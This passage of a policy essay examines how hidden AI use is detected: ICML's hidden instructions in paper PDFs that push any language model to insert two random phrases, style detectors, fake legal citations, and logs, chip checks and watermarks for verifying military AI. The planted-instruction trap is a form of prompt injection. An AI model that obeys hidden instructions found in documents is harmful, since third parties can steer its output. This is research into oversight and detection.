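Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers. If a reviewer uploads a paper to a chatbot and submits its answer, the result looks much like any other review. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For 2026, it received 24,661 papers and placed some reviewers under a full ban and others under a permissive policy. Reviewers under the permissive policy could use a model to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or write the review. ICML warned that it might reject violators' own papers.

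*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the organisers caught some of the reviewers who broke the ban. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases almost certainly came from a model that had read the file. Someone checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

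The organisers screened about 53,000 reviews written under the ban and found violations in 795 of them (1.5%), by 506 reviewers. All 506 had asked for the ban or said they would accept either policy. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were authors who had to review in return for submitting their own work, and the conference rejected their 497 papers.

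Agarwal and colleagues admit that the method was easy to evade and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. It mostly caught reviewers who uploaded the PDF to a language model and pasted its answer into their review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later anonymous survey that excluded the violators already caught. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) said they had used a language model anyway.

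About 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those who were not caught had used AI, about 2,400 violators went undetected, and the hidden text caught about 18% of all violators. In the formal models' terms, observability averaged about 0.18 but was close to zero for anyone who rewrote the AI's answer. This estimate is rough because fewer than one in ten reviewers responded to the survey, and violators may have been less willing to respond or to confess.

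Acceptance decisions would not have revealed the violators either. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. Anyone who judged compliance by its effects, as some lawyers propose for air strikes, would have had no reason to investigate.

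### What detectors find, and whom they accuse

Other estimates rely on programs that detect the style of AI-written text. For *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained one on reviews from 2021 and applied it to samples from later years. The table gives the share of reviews it classified as AI-written at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and at the journal *Nature Communications*.

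| Year | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

False alarms seem to be rare, since the program flagged only 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022, which were written before ChatGPT existed. We know less about what it misses. Shen and Wang trained it on reviews generated by a single model, DeepSeek, and think their figures understate partial help from AI. They also cite an analysis in which the detection company Pangram judged about 21% of ICLR reviews to be fully AI-written.

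Even a low error rate leads to many false accusations when a detector checks many reviews. *Gen-Review* (2025) tested a detector set to flag 1% of human texts by mistake, and it flagged six ICLR reviews from 2019 to 2022, before language models were publicly available. At a 1% error rate, 53,000 honest reviews, each by a different person, would lead to about 530 false accusations. Hidden text leads to almost no false accusations but misses most violators. A style detector may catch more of them, but it also leads to more false accusations.

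Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on a sample of ICML reviews, and it classified only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. If that is right, AI contributed to nearly half of these reviews, far more than the 1.5% that the hidden text exposed. But the ban allowed ordinary grammar checkers, and some of these may change a text enough to confuse a detector.

ICLR uses detectors only to choose which cases a person should examine, and it punishes concrete faults such as invented references. Its 2026 policy lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it, so the share of AI-written reviews does not show how often reviewers break the rules.

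NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, went further in 2026 by requiring people to write most of the text themselves in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 178 of 969 papers (18.4%), mainly because of Pangram's scores. In 22 of these cases, the authors had denied using AI or left the declaration blank. The organisers had first tested the detector on 159 papers from another conference in 2022, and it classified none as at least half AI-written. In a small test, it also did not flag light copy-editing or any passages in which AI had written 20% or less.

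For another 123 papers, the authors had to prove their innocence, for example with earlier drafts showing that the ideas predated the AI edits. An honest author who had kept no drafts could have trouble doing so.

### Invented citations in court

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting case law may receive a convincing reference to a decision that no court ever made. If the lawyer cites it in a court filing, the error is easy to find as long as somebody checks the reference, and the signature on the filing identifies the person responsible. The invented case is also a strong sign that AI was involved.

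The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 worldwide, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

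Charlotin warns that the database does not track all fake citations, let alone all use of AI in court filings. It mostly records carelessness that a judge noticed and wrote about. If a lawyer uses the same chatbot but checks every reference, the brief looks ordinary. That lawyer can, at little risk, ignore a judge's order to disclose any use of AI.

Penalties have sometimes been severe. *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, from the law library of the University of Illinois Chicago, describes a court that made an attorney pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees. The court also recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the attorney incompetent to practise. But the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn notes that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

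One reason may be that many of these lawyers did not know they were filing anything false. Unlike the violators in the formal models, someone who believes a citation is real sees no risk to weigh. Penalties can still make people more careful if they learn how often the tools go wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal research systems gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. An officer who trusts a faulty recommendation likewise may not respond to threats of punishment until he has reason to doubt the software.

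### Asking people who have something to hide

Surveys can reach careful users whom courts and conference organisers miss, provided people answer honestly. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About half of the employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and over half reported concealing AI use and presenting its output as their own. People may also hide AI use that breaks no rule, because admitting to it can lose them others' trust.

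*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used a design that protects respondents better. It surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Of the 504 workers asked directly, 11.3% said the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study" was true. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, put the share among the other 1,996 at 14.2%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so anonymity made no clear difference.

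Sehgal and colleagues also compared what people say with what they do. In a separate sample, 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories and Prolific records. The histories showed that 68.4% of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers said they used ChatGPT weekly. If those people behaved like the 408, at least 43% of all workers had used it on a study, three times the estimate from the list experiment.

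Some of them may have forgotten. The 408 workers had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and had used ChatGPT for help with only 1% of those studies. Others may not have counted a quick question as help. A design that protects respondents removes the fear of exposure, but it can't correct for poor memory or a generous view of one's own conduct. An anonymous survey of officers about how carefully they review targets would have the same problem.

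Academic surveys have other limitations. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) asked students to respond to statements such as "I intend to conceal my use of AI tools in coursework". The responses measure intention, so they don't show how many students hid their use. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) asked 214 university teachers indirect questions, because people may answer direct ones cautiously, but it included only teachers who already used generative AI for work. On peer review, Shen and Wang cite a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half said they had used AI tools while reviewing manuscripts.

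### Whether enforcement changed conduct

Few of these settings have comparable counts from before and after a change in rules or penalties. The figures for American lawyers come from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026).

| Setting | Change in rules or penalties | Earlier figure | Later figure | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML reviews | Full ban in 2025; two policies and hidden text in 2026 | No count | 22.5% of those under the ban admitted use | Rewritten for some reviewers, tightened for others |
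| NeurIPS position papers | Human-written text required from 2026 | 8.2% of papers got the maximum AI score in 2025 | 28.2% in 2026 | Tightened, while AI use grew |
| American lawyers | Heavier penalties | 14 decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 | 361 by 10 October 2026 | Tightened and partly rewritten |
| Prolific studies | None | About 1% of submissions used AI | No detectable change in over three years | Enforcement nearly absent, AI use still rare |
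| Workplaces | Varies by employer | No comparable count | About half of employees admitted breaking policy | Often ignored |

In another NeurIPS track, the share of papers scoring at least 90% rose more than tenfold in the same year. AI writing was already spreading quickly, so the rise at NeurIPS does not prove that its rule failed. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepared with AI. If that number quadrupled between 2025 and 2026, the rate of careless filings fell even though the number of decisions rose. Judges may also have become better at spotting invented cases.

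ICML provides the best evidence that a rule changed behaviour, because the organisers randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who would accept either one. Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban seems to have kept AI out of about one review in eight. Among reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% mentioned the policy. This suggests that the moral cost m deterred them, though some may have feared being caught by the hidden text.

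Even under the permissive policy, 36.5% of the reviewers surveyed admitted to at least one prohibited use. Many reviewers blamed heavy workloads or said they were unsure what was allowed. A full ban is easier to understand than a rule that depends on the blurry line between polishing a judgment and forming one. Officers who review a machine's recommendations have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

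The threat of punishment can hardly explain why AI use stayed rare on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which a worker had used ChatGPT despite explicit instructions not to use AI, and the researchers had paid for every one. Perhaps most tasks were too short for a chatbot to save much time, so G, the gain from a violation, was small. The 5% of workers who used ChatGPT most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, which suggests that most people can keep following a rule while a few break it repeatedly.

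Kim and colleagues asked people involved in reviewing for ICML whether they would prefer a different policy if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered, 315 said their preference would stay the same, 29 said it would change, and the rest gave no clear answer. This is weak evidence against Popitz's fear that knowing about violations weakens support for a rule, because people can go on supporting a rule that they no longer follow themselves.

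Some norms had lost support or could not be enforced, so organisers rewrote them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that some senior researchers considered earlier bans unrealistic. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive policy. The organisers accepted that they could not enforce every part of the new rules. Courts have meanwhile put more emphasis on the finished filing. A recent rule change described by UNC Law Library requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist, which a judge can check without knowing how the lawyer found them.

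Better AI may remove part of the reason for a ban. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. AAAI-26, a large conference, had already added a clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set up an experiment that let some reviewers use a language model built into the reviewing website. Organisers who provide the tool can see how reviewers use it, which they cannot do when reviewers use a chatbot in private.

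NeurIPS also adopted hidden text to catch reviewers who uploaded papers to outside chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, initially rejected a paper because he mistakenly thought its authors had planted the hidden instructions to manipulate reviewers. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper. Auer objected that using such traps treats reviewers as suspects, but Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

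### What carries over to states and armed forces

Armies also have an incentive to hide their use of AI. Reviewers used AI to save time on work that nobody watched them do, and officers who have to approve hundreds of targets have a stronger reason to do the same. As with lawyers, the careless would probably be easier to catch. An army that boasts about its software or attacks an obviously wrong target draws attention that it could avoid by quietly approving plausible recommendations.

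Punishment is much harder to organise between states. ICML's organisers could reject a violator's papers without anyone else's approval, and judges can fine the lawyers who appear before them. No authority has similar power over a large state, as Russia's veto of the Syria investigation showed. The organisers could also plant text in every file reviewers worked from, because they supplied the files. Inspectors do not control the images and intercepts that a foreign army feeds into its software.

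States also offer too few comparable cases. Kim and colleagues had tens of thousands of similar reviews, so they could assign policies at random and measure small differences. Researchers cannot randomly assign norms to armies, and decisions about nuclear use are too rare for them to calculate a rate of violation.

A single armed force, however, has both an authority that can punish and many similar decisions to compare. A defence ministry could insert faulty recommendations into exercises and count how many officers approved them, much as ICML planted text in its papers. The result would show how much officers check recommendations when they don't know which ones are tests, although outsiders would learn it only if the ministry published it.

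## Technical records and forensic methods

Technical records could prove AI's role in a decision, but only to people who can obtain them and have reason to believe nobody has altered them. The user of an AI system, the company that runs the model, or the hardware that does the computing may hold such records, and the output sometimes carries traces of its origin.

### Sealing the record of a decision

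An investigator judging whether an officer really reviewed a target would need to know what the software recommended, what the officer saw, and when the officer opened the file and approved it. Accounts of the Minab strike suggest that the log should also record the age of the data and any dismissed warnings. Each entry would need an identifier that stays with the target until the order to attack. Without one, a military may be unable to say which of its strikes used AI, as happened to CENTCOM.

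Approval times alone would be weak evidence of careful review, because an officer can keep a recommendation on screen for four minutes without assessing it. Rejection rates are more informative. If a system is right 90% of the time, as officers said of Lavender, about ten of every hundred recommendations are wrong. Officers who reject only one in a hundred must be approving at least nine of those ten mistakes.

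After a bad strike, the army that keeps the log has a reason to rewrite it. A tamper-evident log lets others discover such changes. It uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint that a computer calculates from a record. Changing a single character in the record changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. The log works in four steps:

1. The computer writes an entry for the first approval and calculates its hash.
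2. It adds that hash to the next entry and calculates a new hash from the two together, so each hash depends on every earlier entry.
3. At short intervals, the army sends the latest hash to an outside body, which notes the time.
4. If a dispute arises, the army hands over the entries. The outside body recalculates the hashes and compares the result with the one it already holds.

A toy version shows why a change is visible. An officer spends 240, 15 and 180 seconds on three targets. Starting from zero, the computer multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the seconds spent on the next target and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. Someone later changes the 15 seconds to 150.

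| Target | Seconds, original | Fingerprint | Seconds, altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 40 | 240 | 40 |
| 2 | 15 | 55 | 150 | 90 |
| 3 | 180 | 85 | 180 | 70 |

The outside body holds the number 85, so the altered log fails the check even though the third entry is unchanged. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints, and their designers aim to make it practically impossible to find a different record with the same fingerprint. The outside copy is essential because an army that held the only copy of the chain could recalculate all of it.

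Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a similar method of sealing records to verify a ban on autonomous weapons that still allowed remotely controlled ones. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option, since adding one might require only a new program. But inspectors could use the sealed records to check afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular attack.

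Under their proposal, the state keeps a record of the moments up to and including the order to fire. The record contains what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. A "glass box", so called because all parties know its hardware and software, stores the time and a hash of this record. A second glass box on the weapon records when the weapon fires and stores the code it receives from the console. Inspectors can then check that the order came before the shot and that the weapon was in contact with that console.

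A treaty organisation regularly collects the hashes, which would reveal nothing about military operations even if someone stole them. If anyone later suspects that a weapon acted on its own, the organisation asks the state for the original record and compares it with the hash.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, added that the organisation should wait until the data no longer matter to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. It could choose attacks at random or because they looked suspicious, for example if a reaction was too fast for a human. He expected the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. However, he wrote that the scheme still needed development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

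Inspectors can find a common violation by checking a few randomly chosen records, but a rare one takes many more. If officers approve 30% of attacks carelessly, a random sample of ten records has a 97% chance of including at least one careless approval. If they approve only 1% carelessly, the chance falls to about 10%, and inspectors would need around 300 records to raise it to 95%.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect such records, together with inspections and national intelligence, to deter violations. The first formal model supports this expectation under favourable assumptions. In the model's example, a violation brought a gain of 10 and full exposure a loss of 100. Detection and attribution are certain for a logged attack because the state itself has registered it. Opening slightly more than one record in ten would therefore be enough to deter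 violations, provided that the state logs every attack and the record shows whether someone broke the norm.

That second condition is hard to meet. A video of a hand on a control proves that a person gave the order, but not that the person thought about it. Gubrud and Altmann set a stricter standard, under which the commander must be able to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment or on data that a machine has processed. Many approvals on a system like Maven would probably fail this standard, even if the officer took a long time. Governments that promise human "involvement" have not accepted a standard this strict, so inspectors could not enforce one.

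The proposal also covers only remotely operated weapons. If software in a headquarters recommends a building as a target and a pilot bombs it, no glass box records the recommendation. An army could install a glass box on the targeting computer, but it would have to seal many more kinds of data, and more people would contribute to each decision.

### Records at the company that runs the model

The provider log is probably the best evidence that someone has asked a model for help with weapons design. The company can read it, and police can usually obtain it with a legal order, but foreign governments and the public have to rely on what the company chooses to tell them. A company could seal its log in the same way as an army, which would make it harder to delete an embarrassing exchange unnoticed. However, many companies delete conversations after a set period to protect privacy, and a hash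 cannot restore them.

Provider logs are least useful for monitoring armed forces. If a military runs a copy of a model on a classified network, any record of its requests belongs to the military. Anthropic's chief executive could not say how the Pentagon had used Claude in Iran because the company had no access. A contract could require the military to keep logs, but the company could check them only with permission and staff who have security clearance.

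Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no provider log. Any evidence would be on that person's own computer, which investigators would have to find first.

### What the chips could prove

Using a powerful AI model at scale takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Three papers examine how governments could use these chips to check one another's compliance: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). The first two concentrate on the most powerful models, while the third covers civilian and military models of all sizes. None was written to explain a particular air strike, and the methods they describe differ in how much they could reveal about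 AI's role in a decision.

| Study | Main focus | Available early | Needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Training and use that occupy thousands of chips for months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips and external monitoring devices |
| Scher and Thiergart | Location of chips, large training runs, tests of models | Physical inspections of data centres | Most technical methods, which need years of research |
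| Harack and colleagues | Training and use in data centres; weapons more tentatively | Checks on pooled resources | Rules for data centres, in one to three years of intense work |

Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that nobody is using large numbers of chips without declaring it. They describe three technical methods: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Each could in principle handle both checks on its own, so a weakness in one would not make the whole system fail. But all three need substantial research before inspectors could rely on them against a state determined to cheat.

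This would reveal little about most targeting, because a few requests to rank possible targets do not occupy thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues say small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. They think the chips' own security features and the devices that record data passing between chips might also cover small-scale use of the most powerful models, whereas power sensors could easily miss it.

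One method that Scher and Thiergart favour is for inspectors to limit the amount of data that can pass between groups of chips. The chips could still answer questions in text, but they could not efficiently take part in a large training run. If this worked, other governments would know that a data centre was not training a huge new model, but they would know nothing about what its users were asking. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring use critical to many policy goals, but difficult. One promising approach is to prevent a model from leaving a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely.

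Harack and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal for verifying how AI is used. The data centre's hardware would produce a sealed fingerprint of each computation as it happens. Once the fingerprints can no longer be changed, the inspecting state would pick some at random. The inspected state would then bring the original data for those computations to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Software that both sides have examined would check the data against the agreed rules and release only the result.

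They judged in 2025 that compliance with rules on computation in data centres could not yet be verified, but that it could become verifiable. A crash programme for a few data centres might take about a year. Parts of such verification already work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which several organisations inspected a program together and ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. It relied on confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that keeps data hidden during processing. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models, but would not trust it to protect state secrets against a great power.

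Even a perfect system of this kind would not record what the people using the model did or intended. Harack and colleagues point out that the same model answer can be acceptable or forbidden depending on who asked for it and why. In a headquarters, the chips might prove that a model recommended a certain building at 14:02, but not that an officer then checked the photographs. Inspectors would need the chips' record to establish AI's role and the user's log to judge whether the human control was real.

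The prospects are worse for weapons that carry their own AI, such as drones. Harack and colleagues rate rules on these weapons as verifiable to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it, so states hesitate to show inspectors anything. The logging scheme that Gubrud and Altmann proposed needs no speculative technology, but checking the records against the laws of war requires judgment. Software that could make this judgment would be very hard to write, and human inspectors would learn military secrets while making it.

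If a violation occurs on rented chips, inspectors also have to decide whether to blame the cloud company or its customer. Baker and colleagues suggest deciding this by giving cloud companies a duty to report violations. A cloud company should normally notice a violation on its own chips before an international inspector does. If it reports the customer, the customer is probably to blame, and if it doesn't, its silence suggests it was complicit. The same reasoning could apply to a government and the companies on its territory.

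This rule is fair only if the company can see what its customers are doing. Customers often buy confidential computing so that the cloud company cannot see their work, and a company without access to a classified system cannot report what happens in it. Negotiators would have to decide whether such companies may plead ignorance. Allowing this defense will lead violators to choose companies that cannot see their work. Without it, cloud companies will want to inspect customers' work, which many governments and businesses would refuse to allow.

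### Marks and style in the output

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In one simple method for text, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count how many words come from the favoured half.

One way to watermark text is to make the model favor a randomly chosen half of its vocabulary each time it picks a word. In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 should come from the favored half by chance, and 140 or more would do so less than once in 100 million texts. In a text of only 20 words, the same proportion (14 words or more) would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A watermark is therefore much stronger evidence in a long report than in a two-line order. Google has used a more elaborate method to mark text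 from its Gemini models since 2024 and has released it for other developers to use. The lack of a watermark is only weak evidence that a text was not written by AI, since it may have come from a model that does not add one.

Detectors look for the style of AI writing and need no cooperation from the developer. In the conference tests, Shen and Wang's program had a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Pangram's detector had no false alarms in 159 papers, but with so few papers, its true rate could still be almost 2%. These rates come from academic prose and may not hold for military documents, which are often short and formulaic.

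A watermark or telltale style shows at most that AI produced the words, not whose judgment they express. A staff officer might write an analysis herself and ask a model to fix the grammar, or she might put a model's judgment in her own words. Many recommendations also contain no prose to examine, since a target may reach the officer as coordinates and a score. These methods are therefore better suited to peer review or propaganda than to targeting.

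### Inspecting part of the software, or limiting something visible

Inspectors could also examine a weapon before anyone uses it. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed dividing a weapon's software into zones to make this less intrusive. A state could keep most of the software secret, including the operating system, in "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contained AI. The part that releases the weapon would be in an open "verification zone", where inspectors could trace each instruction to its source. The weapon would fail the inspection if an instruction to fire could come from a quarantine zone. A hash of the approved code would help inspectors notice changes on later visits.

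This suits a norm that a person must give the command to fire. It would show little about how that person reached the decision, because the trail would end at a human, as the norm requires, even if the human had copied a recommendation from another screen. Mittelsteadt expects some states to get around any such system, but argues that verification is still useful if it detects cheating in time to respond or leaves potential cheats unsure whether they would be detected.

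Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest regulating a weapon's physical features rather than its software. A drone's size, weight, range and weapons are easier to observe than its software and harder to change. If governments fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers.

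Several Cold War treaties took the same approach. They banned or limited whole classes of missiles, although governments mainly feared the nuclear warheads, because inspectors could recognise a missile more easily than they could tell what it carried. In the terms of the formal models, this approach removes the need to establish AI's role, because a forbidden drone, like a nuclear explosion, is itself a violation, whatever software the drone runs.

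States would have to give up weapons they consider harmless to get rid of those they fear. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, but he thinks it is too late, since around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Scharre and Lamberth themselves regard military value as the most important obstacle to arms control, and small drones have become very useful in war.

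They also suggest rules on behaviour that others can see, such as how an uncrewed ship must act near other vessels. Neither approach helps much with software that recommends targets or advises a president. Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Lin's point about missile silos comes closest, because governments can limit the weapons that make a hasty decision tempting even if they cannot inspect the decision.

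### Withheld and incomplete records

A state can refuse to hand over the record of a disputed attack. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation, or presume that the state is hiding one. Either rule gives an innocent state a reason to cooperate, but the presumption can be wrong, as it was about Iraq before the 2003 war. Sealed records might have reduced that danger, because a government that fears spies in the inspection team could release a single file instead of letting inspectors into a palace.

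Checking that a log is complete is harder than checking that its entries are unchanged. A hash can prove that nobody has changed an entry, but not that every decision was logged. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the second box on the weapon helps because a shot without a matching order would be noticeable. Baker and colleagues address the same problem by trying to account for all large groups of chips, so that any hidden use would require undeclared chips.

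Outsiders can partly check an army's records of its air strikes. If monitors count 153 strikes in a country and the army has deposited seals for only 140, it has 13 to explain. Some may be counting errors or another air force's strikes, but outsiders would at least have a specific discrepancy to ask the army about. When a president's staff consult a model for advice, outsiders have no independent count of the consultations, so they cannot tell whether any are missing from the log.

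A seal also protects a record only from the moment someone applies it, and it cannot show that what the operator saw was true. If an outdated database listed a school as a barracks, even a perfect log would preserve the mistake. Investigators could still use the log to see which data misled the operator and whether a warning appeared.

### Records that reveal too much

Inspection exposes secrets, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. The delays, hashes and neutral computers in the schemes above are meant to reduce it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that better technology will solve the problem, because improving a tool for checking compliance often makes it better for spying too. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how much computing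 power a country could mobilise in a crisis. The inspected state also has to consider what a future AI system could infer from the same data.

Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads states to share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. He recommends that the parties test in advance what each method would reveal beyond compliance, and let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept.

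His examples concern limits on training, but the argument applies even more strongly to targeting. An enemy who read a log of what officers saw and how quickly they decided would learn which sensors work, what the army knows and how fast it can react. Some of this information is harmless after a year, but methods and habits last longer, and in a long war the records might never become safe to release.

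No technical test can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, and Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. Gubrud and Altmann mention that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers even though these bans have no compliance measures. But those weapons leave injuries that a doctor can recognise, and a hasty approval leaves no comparable evidence.

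### The liar's dividend

When the public knows that evidence can be faked convincingly, guilty people can dismiss true evidence as a fabrication, even if they never make a fake themselves. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage. In the yellow rain affair, a doubtful charge similarly made it easier to dismiss a correct one.

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a report of a scandal misinformation. The politicians won back some support when the report was in writing, but mostly not when there was a video. This is a problem for norms on hidden AI use, since the evidence would usually consist of logs, screenshots and written testimony. AI-generated video has become far more convincing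 since the experiments, so recordings may now be easier to deny.

Sealed records could reduce the liar's dividend by making it easier to disprove forgeries and confirm genuine leaks. An army accused on the basis of a forged screenshot could produce the real entry and show that it matched the hash deposited on the day of the attack. If an insider leaked a complete entry, the body holding the hashes could authenticate it without the army's help. This check requires an exact copy of the entry, so it would not work for a photograph of a screen or an officer's memory of what the screen displayed.

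## Disclosure by governments and companies

A sealed log can confirm that a record is genuine, but only after someone releases the record. Governments and AI companies hold most of the records that could establish AI's role in an air strike or a leader's decision. Few rules require them to publish any of these records, and those governments and companies that publish them are often worse off as a result.

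### What governments must publish now

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state to check whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon or method of warfare before adopting it. A thorough review of targeting software would cover how the developers tested it, how often it failed and what its operators were supposed to do. An investigator would want much the same information after a bad strike. But Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. The United States, which never joined the protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy and has released a few of the results, for example on rifle ammunition. Malik, Nayak and colleagues write in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

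Decision-support systems may never get a review, because lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or a method of warfare. A review can also go out of date when the military replaces the model.

Civilian AI laws do not fill the gap in disclosure about military and national security uses. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exemption depends on use, a company could have to give regulators documentation for a model it sells to a hospital but not for the same model used in a military headquarters.

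American rules on military AI are mostly internal. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes a Pentagon directive under which senior officials must review autonomous weapons before approving them. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. A 2024 presidential memorandum added safeguards for AI in national security, but agencies may waive them if they would impede critical operations too much. The Pentagon has since halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing. The cost of military AI is also uncertain, because the Brennan Center's count of at least $75 billion for AI-driven programmes since 2016 excludes secret programmes and those where the extent of AI use is unclear.

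Governments that join voluntary declarations promise more openness but decide for themselves how much to disclose. States that endorse the American political declaration of 2023 promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but the declaration sets no common format for this information and creates no body to check it. Support for such texts may also be shrinking. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China signed.

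### Congress and the Minab findings

A legislature that controls the military's budget can demand more disclosure than the public can. Members of Congress have tried since the spring to obtain the Pentagon's investigation of the strike on the school in Minab, and their attempts show the extent of that power.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a penalty for overdue disclosures to its annual defence bill. Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office could spend no more than 25% of its travel money until the committee received the overdue material, including the investigations of Minab and of three strikes in Yemen in 2025. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) quotes the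 bill's demand for "unredacted civilian harm investigations". The House committee also adopted a reporting requirement on Minab, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would have required the Pentagon's comptroller to report every 30 days, until the documents arrived, on how much travel money was left.

More than two dozen Democratic senators then asked for an unclassified version within a week. In their letter of 13 July, they found "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). They also wanted a plan to prevent a repetition. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing.

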